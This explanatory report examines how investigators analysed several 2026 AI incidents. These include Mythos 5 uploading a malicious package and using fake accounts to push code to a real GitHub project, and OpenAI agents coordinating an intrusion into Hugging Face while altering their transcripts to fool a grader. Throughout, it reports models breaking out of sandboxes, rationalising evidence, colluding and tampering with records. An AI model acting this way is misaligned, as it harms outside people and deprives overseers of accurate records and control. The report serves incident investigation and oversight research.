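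A model's actions show how far it was willing to go and what it neglected to do. Anthropic argues that a capture-the-flag task is unlikely to include a search for cryptocurrency, and that the model was negligent because it never systematically tested whether the internet it had reached was real. The criticism of negligence applies regardless of what the model believed.

The same action can have several explanations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the example of a model that deletes important material, which may be working against its users, or may have misunderstood them, received conflicting instructions or reacted to something odd in the situation. Mythos 5 might have uploaded its package because it thought the registry was a copy, because it did not care whether the registry was real, or because it never needed to decide.

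### Chain of thought

Anthropic's investigators relied mainly on reading the model's chain of thought alongside its actions, which can reveal things the actions alone would not. At action 81, Mythos 5 noticed the bot protection on PyPI's registration page and wrote that it "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82, it correctly reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, but then talked itself into being fairly confident that the internet was simulated.

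A model's written reasoning can still leave out what caused it to act as it did. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option, and picked out the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Those models are old now, but Anthropic cites newer evidence that models do not put everything they are thinking into words, from evaluations in Mythos 5's system card (the report that accompanies a model's release) and a 2026 paper by Betley and colleagues.

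Training can make a model's chain of thought less reliable as evidence. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that a model penalised for writing about cheating can learn to cheat without writing about it. Developers therefore try not to train on the chain of thought at all. Anthropic disclosed in August that several misconfigurations had caused it to do so in a fraction of its training runs. It did not connect this error to Mythos 5 in particular.

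Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models have much more trouble concealing their reasoning when a task is too difficult to do without it (*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, 2025). Most of Mythos 5's planning is probably of this kind, since a model can hardly run an attack for many hours without working out the steps. But the July explanation relied on the remark that the internet is simulated, which deserves less trust because the model could have uploaded the package without writing it.

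Anthropic then checked how well that remark fitted the evidence. It showed the output of each of the model's tool calls, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. In the original run, the model clearly called the output real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the output as part of the simulation in 72% and did not address the question in the remaining 27%.

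The comparison is not quite even, because investigators asked the copies a direct question, while the original model was working on its task and had to raise the matter unprompted. The copies also lacked the original prompt, which said there was no internet access, and a model has some reason to trust its operator about that. But once Mythos 5 had found several real-world domains, the operator's statement deserved much less weight. The result shows that the model could recognise the evidence and that its context led it to read that evidence differently, which counts heavily against step 4.

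A persuasive chain of thought can also mislead its reader. The Anthropic monitor that would have missed the Mythos 5 incident flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it saw the reasoning, and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. But the monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because that model had written in its reasoning about the harm it noticed.

### Answers to follow-up questions

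Investigators can also question the model about its actions. They cut a transcript off partway through, add a message from a human as if someone had interrupted the run, and record the model's reply. Doing this at many points let Anthropic track how Mythos 5's answers changed.

Shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged a possible real-world impact in up to 88% of answers. This share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the package went online, at about action 1,400. It then jumped to about 40% after a compaction, in which software replaces the older part of a long transcript with a summary. Because shortening the history changed the answers this much, they must depend on more than the evidence.

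When investigators described the question as a private note that operators would not see, the share of answers acknowledging harm rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people, though it says the effect is not large. A related comparison found a smaller difference, with the model acknowledging harm 13% of the time right after dangerous actions and 17% after other actions.

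In some answers, Mythos 5 admitted a small chance of doing real harm. When investigators asked why it was carrying on, it took the admission back in 56% of these cases and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7%. It once put the chance that its target was real at 5%, but when challenged, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2% without new evidence. The two answers can't both be honest reports of the same belief, so this is direct evidence against step 2. It does not show which answer was wrong, or that the model was deliberately lying.

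The wording of a question can produce the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 said in 75% of answers that it had authorisation to access the system it was attacking. When investigators asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that it did not cover such a system. The internal research model at least partly admitted bias in every answer, but the question included the claim that the model was explaining away one side of the evidence. A model that tends to agree with people might concede either point without having examined it. Such questions probably encourage a concession but do not force one, since Mythos 5 admitted bias in only about 23% of answers about its own transcript.

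### Resampling with edited evidence

None of this tests step 3, because a model can misreport its belief and still act on it. To find out whether a belief affected the action, investigators have to change the belief and see whether the action changes too. Resampling approximates this by editing what the model has just seen, keeping the earlier transcript unchanged, and running the model again from that point many times.

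Anthropic chose two points in Mythos 5's run. At action 58, the model was exploring the infrastructure and had done nothing harmful, and at action 67, it was about to commit to the malicious package. The investigators edited the previous turn or added one so that the output pointed more clearly to the real world or to a simulation, such as by inserting real or fake security certificate details. They then let Mythos 5 continue for five turns and had another language model grade its actions.

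The edits changed what the model wrote but had no clear effect on what it did. At action 67, more realistic evidence raised the share of re-runs in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it took actions outside its sandbox in about 45% of re-runs, whether the evidence was unedited, more realistic or more artificial. At action 58, it did so in roughly 74% to 89% of re-runs, again with no significant effect from the edits. In one re-run, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

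This was the strongest evidence against the July account. If belief in the simulation had caused the attack, much more doubt about the simulation should have prevented some attacks.

A further test supported part of the account. Investigators added one line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. Mythos 5 then never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it. The model therefore did take account of whether the host was real when the prompt left no room for doubt. The results fit best with a model that was willing to act as long as a simulation remained possible, even if it did not believe it was in one. Saying that it "knew" the internet was real and attacked anyway would go beyond this evidence, just as the July explanation went beyond the chain of thought.

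Anthropic also found what it calls a momentum effect. At points close to a harmful action, it inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model had read, the model stopped 90% of the time. When the model had taken one turn since the reminder, it stopped 55% of the time, and after three turns, 40%. Without a reminder it never stopped. So the model took any given step partly because it had taken the steps before it, which neither the belief nor the evidence explains.

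Resampling also has limits. The model starts from a transcript that may already contain its misbehaviour, and inserted text never quite matches the real environment. Absolute rates also depend on how the graders define an action. In another Anthropic experiment at the same action 67, Mythos 5 went ahead in about 77% of re-runs, but that experiment sampled a single turn and used a different measure. Anthropic says it has most confidence in comparisons between conditions, and the argument about Mythos 5 relies on those comparisons.

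### Why the other two models came out differently

The internal research model also wrote that it was in a simulation, but it had investigated first. When its target machine shut down midway through the task, it searched for the target online. It then spent roughly 50,000 tokens (units of text, often a short word or part of one) testing whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. Its reading of the evidence was also biased. Separate copies of the model took 66% of the evidence as real, while the model itself took only 31% as real. However, some evidence did suggest a simulation. A well-known public storage location was missing, and some replies came back implausibly fast.

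This model's actions followed its belief much more closely. Anthropic re-ran it, for up to ten actions at a time, from the point where it had recognised a real company and stopped. It backed off in 5.5% of re-runs with the transcript unedited, and in none when a fictitious company's name replaced the real one. The investigators then wrote the opening words of the model's reasoning for it. The model backed off in every re-run when the opening described the situation as real, in none when it described the situation as simulated, and in 14% when it was neutral. The neutral result shows that inserting text has some effect in itself, but far too little to explain a rise to 100%.

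The evidence supports step 3 fairly well for the research model. But the experiment also undermined a reassuring point in the July report. Anthropic had pointed out that only its most recent model stopped once it recognised a real target, and had said this was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately. A 5.5% stopping rate suggests the stop was partly luck. If each set of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and 90% within 400. If the chances were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

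Having no way to end a broken task without penalty also seems to have contributed to the model's behavior. When investigators changed the instructions to allow this, in every re-run the model gave up within four turns of finding its target gone. When the re-runs started later, after the model had begun reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of them.

Opus 4.7 never needed the idea of a simulation. In 89% of follow-up answers it said that the company was real, and its reasoning treated the company as part of the exercise. What mattered was therefore what it believed about permission, and the edits bore this out:

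| What investigators added to the transcript | Re-runs in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A domain registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A banner on the site saying access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Anthropic still judged this model reckless because its reasoning questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of re-runs. The model hardly ever examined the belief it acted on, but it usually stopped when there was a plain sign that the belief was false, whereas Mythos 5 needed evidence much closer to proof before it stopped.

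The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 has had only a preliminary assessment. The model never called its surroundings simulated, and it tried to give up eight times. Anthropic considers its case less worrying than the other three.

### A second incident with the same model

One transcript is a narrow basis for judging Mythos 5, and Anthropic was investigating its own product. The incident at AISI, which had deliberately given the model internet access, allowed a partial check. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) published its own investigation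 the same day, 23 October.

The model's claim of a simulation had narrowed from the whole internet to the people on it, but it still allowed for the attack. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model wrote that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but it still appears to have concluded that the project's developers were part of the scenario.

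Anthropic again edited the transcript and re-ran it. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the model began the attack in 83% of re-runs, but in only 13% when investigators edited its notes before the attack to warn that its actions could harm real people. It also reports that once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of re-runs, and in 5% when it saw explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that three other models began the attack in 0 to 13% of re-runs from the same point.

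AISI's results were less reassuring. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that the rate of attacks did not fall when AISI's researchers told the model clearly that its target was a real person outside the evaluation. The model often said that continuing would cause harm and then continued. This is a clearer failure of step 3 than anything in the PyPI case, where an unambiguous statement did stop the upload. The two findings may be compatible, since Anthropic's figures suggest that a warning works much better before the model has committed to a course of action than afterwards. AISI has an interest in how the incident is judged, because it ran the test and chose to leave internet access on, but that gives it no obvious motive to make the model look worse than Anthropic did.

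### Readings of internal activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. If investigators could read a model's beliefs directly from its activations, they would not have to trust what it wrote. Anthropic used two tools to examine activations. The template lens measures how much an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. Natural language autoencoders turn activations into a paragraph of plain text.

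Results from the template lens and the autoencoder suggest that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, the template lens found signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched comparison. The autoencoder found a "this is real" signal in 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called its environment simulated. For example, when the model's reasoning mentioned a simulated payment page, the autoencoder's text described the page as real.

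Anthropic describes these results as inconclusive by themselves, which seems right. The autoencoder can confabulate, or fluently describe something that is not there. Interpreting the figure of 44 out of 234 also requires knowing how often the tool reports "this is real" when a model is in a simulation, and Anthropic does not give that rate alongside the figure.

The autoencoder's readings of rationalisation may only describe the text the model was writing. In 103 of 2,430 follow-up answers, it repeatedly produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing" while the model was writing an argument that its actions were harmless. The internal research model provided a better comparison, though one based on few cases. Anthropic found a stable signal in 10 of the 210 answers in which that model said it would not attack real targets and then carried on, and no reliable signal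 in answers where it treated the targets as real and stopped.

Anthropic says it trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That experience should mean fewer technical mistakes, but the main weakness of both is still that they depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting it honestly.

### Rebuilding the situation

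The methods so far concern a handful of transcripts, but investigators need many fresh runs to learn what a model tends to do. Anthropic got them from its simulated capture-the-flag exercise, which a model could solve only by leaving the permitted scope. A second model served as an automated auditor, running the scenario and trying to bring out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Five other models ranged from 12% to 39%.

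In a second scenario, Anthropic set ordinary software tasks that a model could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 was the model most likely to try this, but its chart puts Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 70% and Mythos 5 at 59%. Mythos 5.1 never tried. These figures still show a clear improvement in the newest models, but they don't support the claim that Mythos 5 was the worst in every replication.

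Anthropic has several doubts about what the replication shows. The auditor was trying to provoke misconduct, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. Nobody knows how often impossible tasks and unclear permissions occur together in real use. The environment was also simulated, and in every run with severe harm, the model had written that something about the situation was fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it wrote that the whole environment was fake, and in the other 24%, only the people or other parties. Its actions are harder to condemn because it was right that it was in a simulation.

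That last problem affects the question left open in July, which is what a model does when it faces real people and has good evidence that they are real. A simulation cannot contain real people, and more convincing simulations are harder to build. A model that suspects a test may also do more harm because it thinks nobody will suffer, or behave better because it thinks somebody is watching, so the bias could run in either direction.

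Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. Better results in a simulation can't show which explanation is right, because either would produce them.

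Varying a scenario helps more than repeating it to show why a model acted as it did. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) changed 12 features of a model's environment, six strategic and six not, and estimated how much each affected unsanctioned behaviour. They also took steps against circular analysis, in which researchers find a pattern in some data and then count the same data as confirmation. If an attack becomes more common when there is a strategic reason for it, that gives evidence about the model's reasons that a single percentage does not. This approach still depends on the model treating the test environment roughly as it would a real one.

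### Looking for the cause in training

Investigators also looked at the model's training, because explaining why it acted at action 67 does not explain why Anthropic had produced a model that would act that way. Anthropic searched for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

It did find milder versions of the behaviour. A classifier flagged biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. Most of these were small evasions, such as deciding that a test would not check for a broken rule. Only 0.5% of the flagged episodes involved claims that "this isn't real". In one, the model used a colleague's credit card to buy a ticket, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway.

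The model was in a sandbox, and Anthropic suggests that training mostly on simulations may bias models towards assuming they are in one. This is plausible, but the numbers do not establish it. In the computer-use tasks where such excuses were concentrated, they became rarer as Mythos 5's training went on, which would be surprising if training rewarded them. Opus 5 also had a higher rate of these excuses late in training than Mythos 5 (0.21% against 0.14%), but behaved much better in the replication. Finding a behaviour in training data shows where a model could have learned it, but does not show that the model learned it there.

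An experiment on training gives stronger evidence. Anthropic has training tasks that teach a model to respect limits, for instance by giving it an impossible task and rewarding it only if it accepts that the task can't be done. It took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further with more of these tasks. On a test that scores biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, this copy then averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5 and 5.2 for the midway version from which both were trained.

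Anthropic had considered a version of Mythos 5 trained with early forms of these tasks. It released a version without them, which employees found much more usable and which had scored only slightly worse on alignment tests. The company is now "reasonably confident" that removing the tasks was a mistake and thinks the removal probably contributed to the model's misbehaviour. This causal finding covers one influence, measured in simulated scenarios, and doesn't show that the tasks would have prevented the PyPI incident.

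Anthropic also suspects reward hacking. It trained a model on 80 environments that it knew to be open to cheating. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, the model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models ever did. This shows that training on hackable tasks can produce such behaviour, but not that it did so in Mythos 5. Anthropic had been removing those tasks from its production training and does not know how much effect the remaining ones had.

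### What each claim needs

The table shows the minimum evidence needed to support each kind of claim about a model, and how far the evidence on Mythos 5 and the PyPI package meets that minimum.

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it | Position for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| What it did | Logs of its actions, checked where possible against records from the systems it reached | Well supported |
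| What it believed | Statements that follow the evidence and stay consistent when investigators change the wording, the timing and the supposed reader | Unsettled: its answers contradicted each other, and the activation readings are weak |
| That the belief caused the action | Re-runs in which investigators change the evidence for the belief and leave the rest of the transcript alone | Mostly against the July account: doubt changed its words and not its actions, though an outright statement stopped the upload |
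| What it would do elsewhere | Many fresh runs in varied settings, with some reason to think the model treats them as real | Partly supported: it did far more harm than other models in one scenario, which was simulated |
| What in its training caused it | Versions of the model whose training differs in one known respect, compared on the same behaviour | One probable contributor, no single root cause |

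## Whether the records are complete and can be trusted

Anthropic could test its explanations of the Mythos 5 incident because it had a long transcript of the run. An investigator who uses the same methods carefully can still reach a false conclusion if the transcripts are the wrong ones, have gaps, or contain false entries.

Three things can go wrong with the records. Relevant runs may be missing from the set, as when Anthropic's July search missed the transcripts containing a fourth incident. A transcript in the set may have lost part of its content. A person or the model itself may also have altered it. Each problem needs a separate check, because even complete, unaltered transcripts can be a misleading selection.

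The METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face breach is a good case because its report describes the data in unusual detail. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) relied mainly on agent transcripts with their chains of thought and on a copy of the main message board that the agents had built inside Artifactory, with more than 70,000 messages and files.

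### How the choice of transcripts can bias conclusions

OpenAI gave the investigators roughly 285 transcripts, about 80 at first and about 200 later. It had found them by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal infrastructure or of the vulnerabilities the agents used. This method is sensible for learning how a break-in happened but poor for learning how the agents behaved in general, because it selects agents largely for doing the thing under study.

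Suppose that 1,000 agents read the message board, 600 join an attack and 400 ignore it. A search for signs of intrusion will return mostly the 600, and readers will think that nearly every agent took part. Some refusals would still turn up, since an agent may mention the target while declining to attack it, but too few to correct that impression. The search could also give a misleading picture of the agents' motives. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack grew out of a wider effort to fool the test's scorer, and a search for intrusion steps would tend to miss agents that worked only on that effort.

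In mid-August OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the 285. The rule this time was to include every ExploitGym run by the two models between 7 and 13 July whose text contained the board's location and the prefix that agents put on their messages. An agent that read the board and refused to help would match, as would one that led the attack. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents, or 58%, took part, a percentage that makes sense only for a set selected in this way.

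That 58% still applies only to agents that had found the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and no one can tell from that figure what the rest would have done if they had found it.

The broader set also showed that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was the name of an agent, usually one that had handed out hundreds of assignments. The investigators had mistaken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects.

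### Estimating how much is missing

Gaps in a set of transcripts are hard to measure from the transcripts alone. The investigators could measure them here because the message board was a second record of the same activity. If the transcripts were complete, every message on the board should also appear in the transcript of the agent that wrote it. To check this, the investigators drew 100 messages at random, excluding files, and had AI agents search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one.

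They first searched the 285 transcripts for the agents that wrote the 100 messages. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the search traced only three of those. OpenAI searched in more detail and traced six. It then repeated the search with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, traced 25% of them, and estimated the true share at roughly 30% after allowing for missed matches. So the transcripts that OpenAI had selected for signs of the intrusion contained less than a third of the agents' activity related to it.

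The investigators repeated the test on the final collection of about 1,300 transcripts. They found the exact action behind 93 of the 100 messages and a likely author for six more, and failed to trace one. (Their detailed breakdown adds up to 101, but a difference of one hardly matters here.)

For a share *p* in a random sample of *n*, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.93 and *n* = 100, that is about 2.6 percentage points, and doubling it gives a margin of about 5 points either way. This approximation is poor for very small samples and for shares close to 100%, so the ranges below mostly come from an exact calculation. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals, meaning that the method produces a range containing the true value at least about 95 times in 100.

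| Test | Messages traced | Range for the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 285 transcripts, investigators' search | 3 of 15 | 4% to 48% |
| 285 transcripts, OpenAI's search of the same messages | 6 of 15 | 16% to 68% |
| 285 transcripts, OpenAI's larger sample | 25% of about 300 | 20% to 30% |
| About 1,300 transcripts, exact action found | 93 of 100 | 86% to 97% |
| About 1,300 transcripts, at least a likely author found | 99 of 100 | 94.6% to almost 100% |

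Wijk and colleagues say they had "a bit over 90%" of the agents' activity on the board, which fits the fourth row. They also believe the agents in their collection produced "well over 95%" of that activity. This is a fair best estimate, but the sample alone can't quite rule out a figure just below 95%.

Even a small share of missing messages can matter. The board held about 63,000 messages that were not files, and 1% of those, around 630, is plenty for a few agents to plan something of their own. If one kind of message made up 1% of the board, a random sample of 100 messages would miss it about 37% of the time.

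These ranges don't reflect all of the sample's limits. The sample counts messages, so agents that wrote a lot dominate it and agents that only read the board don't appear. It also covers only the main board. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through Artifactory, which the investigators thought plausible but did not check carefully. Agents also exchanged files through outside services. Scans of the transcripts suggest that these other channels carried only a small minority of the relevant traffic.

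The same arithmetic applies to findings about behaviour. The investigators ran classifiers over 10 to 30 transcripts to see whether agents understood that they were doing something unintended. They found no agent that had decided attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. The true share of such agents could still be as high as about 10% if the sample was 30, or about 26% if it was 10. The result is therefore much better evidence that most agents knew they were doing something unintended than that every agent did.

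### Gaps inside a transcript

Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of what the agent had done. The agents' containers sometimes reset, which erased the latest part of the transcript and returned the agent to an earlier state. One agent found messages on the board that it had written but had no record of sending. Other transcripts ended too early. In three cases, a message traced to an agent appeared on the board between 30 minutes and three and a half hours after that agent's transcript stopped.

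Wijk and colleagues used a separate method to estimate that resets had erased 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. A random loss of that size would do little harm, but there was weak circumstantial evidence that some resets happened because agents had broken out of their containers and were experimenting with ways to alter their records. If so, the gaps are concentrated around some of the behaviour that investigators most needed to see.

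The transcripts also gave only approximate start and end times for each run, and no times for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for instance by checking the clock, and estimated the times in between. When they tested this method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours. Stretches with many clock readings were overrepresented in the test.

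The timestamps are accurate enough to show on which day a project began, but may not be accurate enough to show which of two agents had an idea first. For example, at least three agents seem to have altered their records before another agent publicised a way of doing it, but the investigators acknowledge that wrong timestamps could explain this apparent order.

### Records that the agents altered

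At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained tool records that agents had altered. Parts of these transcripts showed false output or a command other than the one that ran. These false entries can mislead human readers, even though in the cases the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning about altering the records was only about fooling the test's automated scorer, not people.

The figure of 96 is a minimum, because the search that produced it missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. They cannot exclude larger alterations that left no trace, but they argue that agents capable of those would probably have left some cases of intermediate size too, and the investigators found none. This argument is reasonable for the period they studied but weaker for the days after 13 July,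 when agents gained further control of OpenAI's infrastructure.

The 7% is the share of transcripts that contain false entries, and those entries make up only a tiny part of each one. They don't overturn the main account of the attack, which rests on hundreds of transcripts, the message board and Hugging Face's own evidence. But investigators can rely less on any single entry. They already had reason to check a model's reasoning, and they can no longer treat the tool output as plain fact, because the model may have produced that too.

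An altered entry is still evidence of what the agent read before its next step, because the technique did not let agents see any output that was missing from the transcript. However, it is no longer good evidence of what happened on the machine. The preparations for the alteration were visible earlier in the same transcript, so someone could discover that a later entry was false if they had the whole transcript, but probably not if they had only an excerpt.

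Agents also tried to edit and delete messages on the board. The investigators saw no attempt succeed and think it unlikely that anyone had changed the copy much. But by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy, agents had administrator access to the cluster that ran Artifactory. The investigators had no transcripts from those last days, so they could not check whether agents had used that access to change the board.

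### Delegating the reading to AI

Three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. There were 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Even if the average had been only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each transcript and 65,000 hours for all of them, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

Hugging Face had a similar problem on its side of the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with AI. The company later warned that AI agents sharply increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

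Wijk and colleagues used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to search every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour and rate the examples they found. Other agents summarised the results. Together, the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators did not have time to read all of it.

The investigators caught several errors. One analysing agent left out a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. Results also depended on how the model interpreted the question. Under a narrow reading, at least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

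A more worrying mistake concerned an agent that had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-looking description. The analysing agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analysing agent review the case, and it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had given the attacker approval. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over a thousand transcripts, but consistently reading agents' behaviour charitably makes the whole group look better than it was.

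This problem is especially serious because GPT-5.6 Sol was itself under investigation. Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, and OpenAI's internal research model accounted for the other 95%. A model may well miss something wrong in reasoning that resembles its own. It might also mislead investigators on purpose. Sol had already cooperated with other agents in work it knew was unwanted, and the investigators feared that reading those agents' messages could make Sol more inclined to side with them. The investigators did not notice any lies, but they are not confident that they would have.

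They reply that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the available time without AI. They accept that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, and say they are less sure of their conclusions than they would be about a simpler incident. Their reply justifies using AI, but not choosing this particular model. A model from another developer would probably share fewer of Sol's blind spots. An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, could have run on OpenAI's own computers, so the transcripts would not have gone to a competitor. The time limit was also part of the arrangement with OpenAI, which extended it twice.

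Investigators who have to delegate the reading to an AI can at least measure how much it misses. They can hide known cases among the transcripts and count how many it finds, and they can read a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag. Wijk and colleagues read some random passages, but they mostly read what their analysing agents had selected. Checking selected passages is a good way to find false alarms, but it won't reveal what the AI overlooked.

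### What would make the records more reliable

**Logs outside the model's reach.** Some of the agents edited log files inside their own containers. This didn't affect the transcripts the investigators used, because OpenAI recorded those by a different mechanism. But the agents could interfere with tool results before they reached the transcript. A second log, kept by systems the agent can't control, would let an investigator compare the command in the transcript with the one that ran. Developers should also give each agent its own credentials, because a shared credential doesn't identify which agent took an action. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same Artifactory credential, and removed it from new workloads after the outage in early July.

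A duty to preserve evidence would be safer if it started with any alert that staff trace to an agent, which in this case means 27 June. If it started only when the developer recognised a serious incident, it would have begun on 19 or 20 July, about a week after the attack ended. OpenAI followed good practice on 5 July when it took the compromised Artifactory service offline and preserved its storage, two weeks before it knew of any link to Hugging Face.

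The duty should cover the model and its software as well as the transcripts. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal research model, which was behind most of the attack, and barred its researchers from using it. There are obvious reasons to lock up a model that has attacked another company, but it meant that the investigators could not question the model or re-run it with edited evidence as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. It would be reasonable to allow supervised access for such tests.

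Investigators need to preserve their own work too. Wijk and colleagues left OpenAI's premises without collecting some of the examples they had found, and could no longer remember what some of their early searches had covered.

OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. They would not have had to rely on OpenAI's word if an outside body had held a copy from the start. If the files are too sensitive to share, a developer could instead deposit a cryptographic hash of each one, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since the deposit, but not that it was accurate or complete at the time, so the developer has to make the deposit early.

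**Logs held by affected organisations.** A developer cannot quietly edit records that belong to somebody else. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered them from logs on an outside code sandbox that the attackers had used. OpenAI did not control these logs, although the agents might have been able to interfere with them.

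Hugging Face also reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts show the agents losing access at that time. But Hugging Face did not have the transcripts, so it could only infer the agents' motive, which it took to be stealing the test's solutions.

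## When an incident fits a known pattern

When Hugging Face inferred that the agents were after the test's solutions, it was also classifying the attack as a known pattern, cheating on an evaluation. A known pattern is a type of failure that somebody has already described. Classifying an incident this way matters because people who recognise the pattern tend to assume they also know the cause and the remedy.

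### Three levels of match

Two incidents can match in behaviour, in cause or in propensity. Their behaviour matches if the models did the same sort of thing, such as attacking a system outside their task. Their causes match if the same feature of the situation or the training produced the behaviour, so a remedy for one should also work for the other. Their propensities match if the models are about equally likely to behave this way across many situations.

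Similar incidents can have different causes. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both attacked real organisations during capture-the-flag exercises, and Anthropic judged both to be reckless. But in Anthropic's re-runs, Mythos 5 did not repeat its original upload when told outright that the host was real. Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was real and had to be told that access was prohibited before it stopped. Labelling real systems more clearly would probably have fixed only the Mythos 5 problem.

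Even when two incidents seem to share a cause, a model's behaviour in one may not predict its behaviour in the other. Mythos 5 and the internal research model had both explained away evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic placed other models at the point where each of these two was about to do something harmful, and checked whether they went ahead on the next turn. Claude Opus 5 held back in every re-run from the Mythos 5 transcript but in almost none from the research model's. Anyone who had tested Opus 5 on only one of the transcripts would have been badly wrong about the other. (Each test covered a single turn that followed another model's actions, so neither result is a rate for ordinary use.)

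### The main types of failure

Seven types come up repeatedly in accounts of the 2026 incidents. One incident can belong to several types, and some entries in this table are open to dispute.

| Type | What it involves | Hugging Face attack | Mythos 5 and the PyPI package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Seeking a high score by a route the task's designers did not intend | Yes for the agents' shared aim; doubtful for agents that gave up their own score | Doubtful: the designers may have intended the route |
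| Recklessness | Pressing on with the task although this could cause harm | Yes | Yes |
| Biased reasoning | Reading evidence selectively to justify an action | Partly: at least one agent treated a peer's approval as permission | Yes |
| Deception | Misleading somebody, or hiding actions | Yes towards the grader; disputed towards people | No towards Anthropic; arguably yes towards PyPI's users |
| Coordination | Working with other agents without permission | Yes | No |
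| Goals beyond the task | Pursuing an aim that the task neither set nor required | Disputed | No evidence of it |
| Misconfiguration | An error by the people who set up the environment | Contributed | Contributed; Anthropic calls it the proximate cause |

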